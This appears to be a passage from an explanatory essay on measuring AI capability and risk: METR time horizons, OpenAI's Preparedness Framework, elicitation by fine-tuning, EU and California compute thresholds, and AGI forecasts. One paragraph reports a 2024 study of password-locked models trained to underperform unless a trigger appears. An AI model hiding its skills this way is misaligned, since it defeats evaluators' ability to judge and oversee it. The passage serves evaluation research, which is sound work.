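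The hours in a four-hour horizon measure human labour, as METR (2026) stresses, not how long a model can work alone. A model that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon measures skill with some breadth, because the tasks vary, but they come mostly from software and related technical work. Long tasks also require some learning, such as finding out how an unfamiliar program works, but the horizon doesn't separate this learning from what the model already knew.

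METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) said in its progress report for February that models had nearly saturated even the expanded set. If the longest tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them, its 50% horizon is longer than any task it has tried, so the estimate depends on the assumed slope, β. The horizon would be 32 hours with a β of 1 and 128 hours with a β of 0.5.

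### Testing dangerous skills one by one

To decide whether a model is safe to release, developers rely on separate tests of particular dangerous skills. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in the first area if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice here is someone with a basic technical background in the field.

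OpenAI judges a model against the threshold in several steps:

1. It runs automated tests with the best tools and settings it has, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around refusals.
2. If the results suggest that the model may be close to the threshold, specialists investigate further, for example with expert testers or trials.
3. An internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises whether the model has reached the threshold.
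4. If it has, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High capability as a precaution. This was sensible because the automated tests mostly consisted of questions, and answering questions about laboratory work is only part of helping someone do it.

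The biology threshold depends only on what a model can help people do, not on its general intelligence or how it learned. The thresholds for self-improvement come closer to measuring a rate. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But the pace of a whole research programme also depends on chips and people, so it doesn't measure how efficiently the model learns.

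### What a skill test can miss

A model that fails a test today may pass after a little more training, or when given a few examples or better tools. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most of the methods raised a benchmark score by more than training with five times as much computation would have. Methods that used fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

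Sometimes the extra training only brings out a skill that the model already had. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to make the models perform well without the password. In Chollet's terms, such a model had a large prior and learned little. For someone worried about misuse, it hardly matters whether a little training teaches a dangerous skill or uncovers one.

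OpenAI's framework allows for this in part. It calls for fine-tuning during the tests if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further. Before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The result is reassuring about the methods OpenAI tried, but somebody else might find a better one.

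A test of learning efficiency alone would have the opposite weakness, because it could miss a model that learns slowly from new examples but is already dangerous because its developer trained it on a huge amount of data. The following invented example shows both weaknesses. Three models take a test of a dangerous skill, on which a score of 60% counts as dangerous.

| Model | Score now | After 100 examples | After 10,000 examples |
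|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| B | 20% | 65% | 75% |
| C | 20% | 22% | 63% |

An ordinary skill test would flag only A and rate B and C as equally safe. A test of how much a model gains from 100 examples would flag only B. Someone deciding whether to release the weights needs the whole row and an estimate of how many examples an attacker could get. If only 500 examples existed, C might be safe to release, but B would not be.

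*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, comes close to such a test. They removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, then measured how much fine-tuning it took to put the knowledge back. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so a model that is slow to learn something through fine-tuning can still learn it quickly from a prompt.

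ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more generally by counting the actions a model needs in unfamiliar games, but the games don't involve any dangerous skill. A combined test would have to use harmless stand-ins for some skills, since nobody should train a model to make a real pathogen to measure how many examples it needs. Testers would also have to repeat it, because each better training method changes all the results.

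### What the law measures

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth of skill, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify how much generality is significant, so the European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 that rely mainly on training computation. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Narrow models do not count even above that threshold, such as one that can only transcribe speech.

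The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and one of several factors it may consider is the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how to measure this adaptability.

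California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a similar structure and a higher threshold. It covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in training, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk and below the Californian one.

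Training computation is easy to count and known before anyone tests the model, which makes it a practical way to decide whom a law covers. It doesn't measure skill or learning efficiency, but it works as a proxy for skill because more training usually produces more skill. The proxy gets worse as training methods improve. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a skill that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later, and a new model with that skill would fall below California's threshold.

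The two laws treat later training differently. California counts the computation used for fine-tuning toward the developer's total. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning that gives a model a dangerous skill could use far less than that.

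California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore uses generality and computation to select developers, and particular skills to define the risks they should look for.

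### How the definition changes a forecast

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level can change by decades depending on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year gap probably has more to do with what each phrase brings to mind than with technology.

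In its question on "weakly general" AI, the forecasting site Metaculus avoids vague phrases by listing tests that a single system must pass: a form of the Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the maths section of an American college entrance exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the game's first level in less than 100 hours of play, which makes learning efficiency part of the definition.

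A second Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI, drops the limit on practice. It requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Forecasters have usually expected this several years after the weaker version. Assembling the car requires a robot, so forecasters who expect robotics to lag have a reason to give a later date even if they expect rapid progress in everything else.

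In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave this about a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The question can't become outdated as a fixed list of tests can, but the answer depends on what Bostrom will count as AGI as well as on what machines will do.

A planner who treats any of these dates as the start of serious danger assumes that an AI needs the abilities in the question to be seriously dangerous. But an AI could help a novice make a pathogen without being able to assemble a model car, and it could arrive years before the Metaculus questions resolve.
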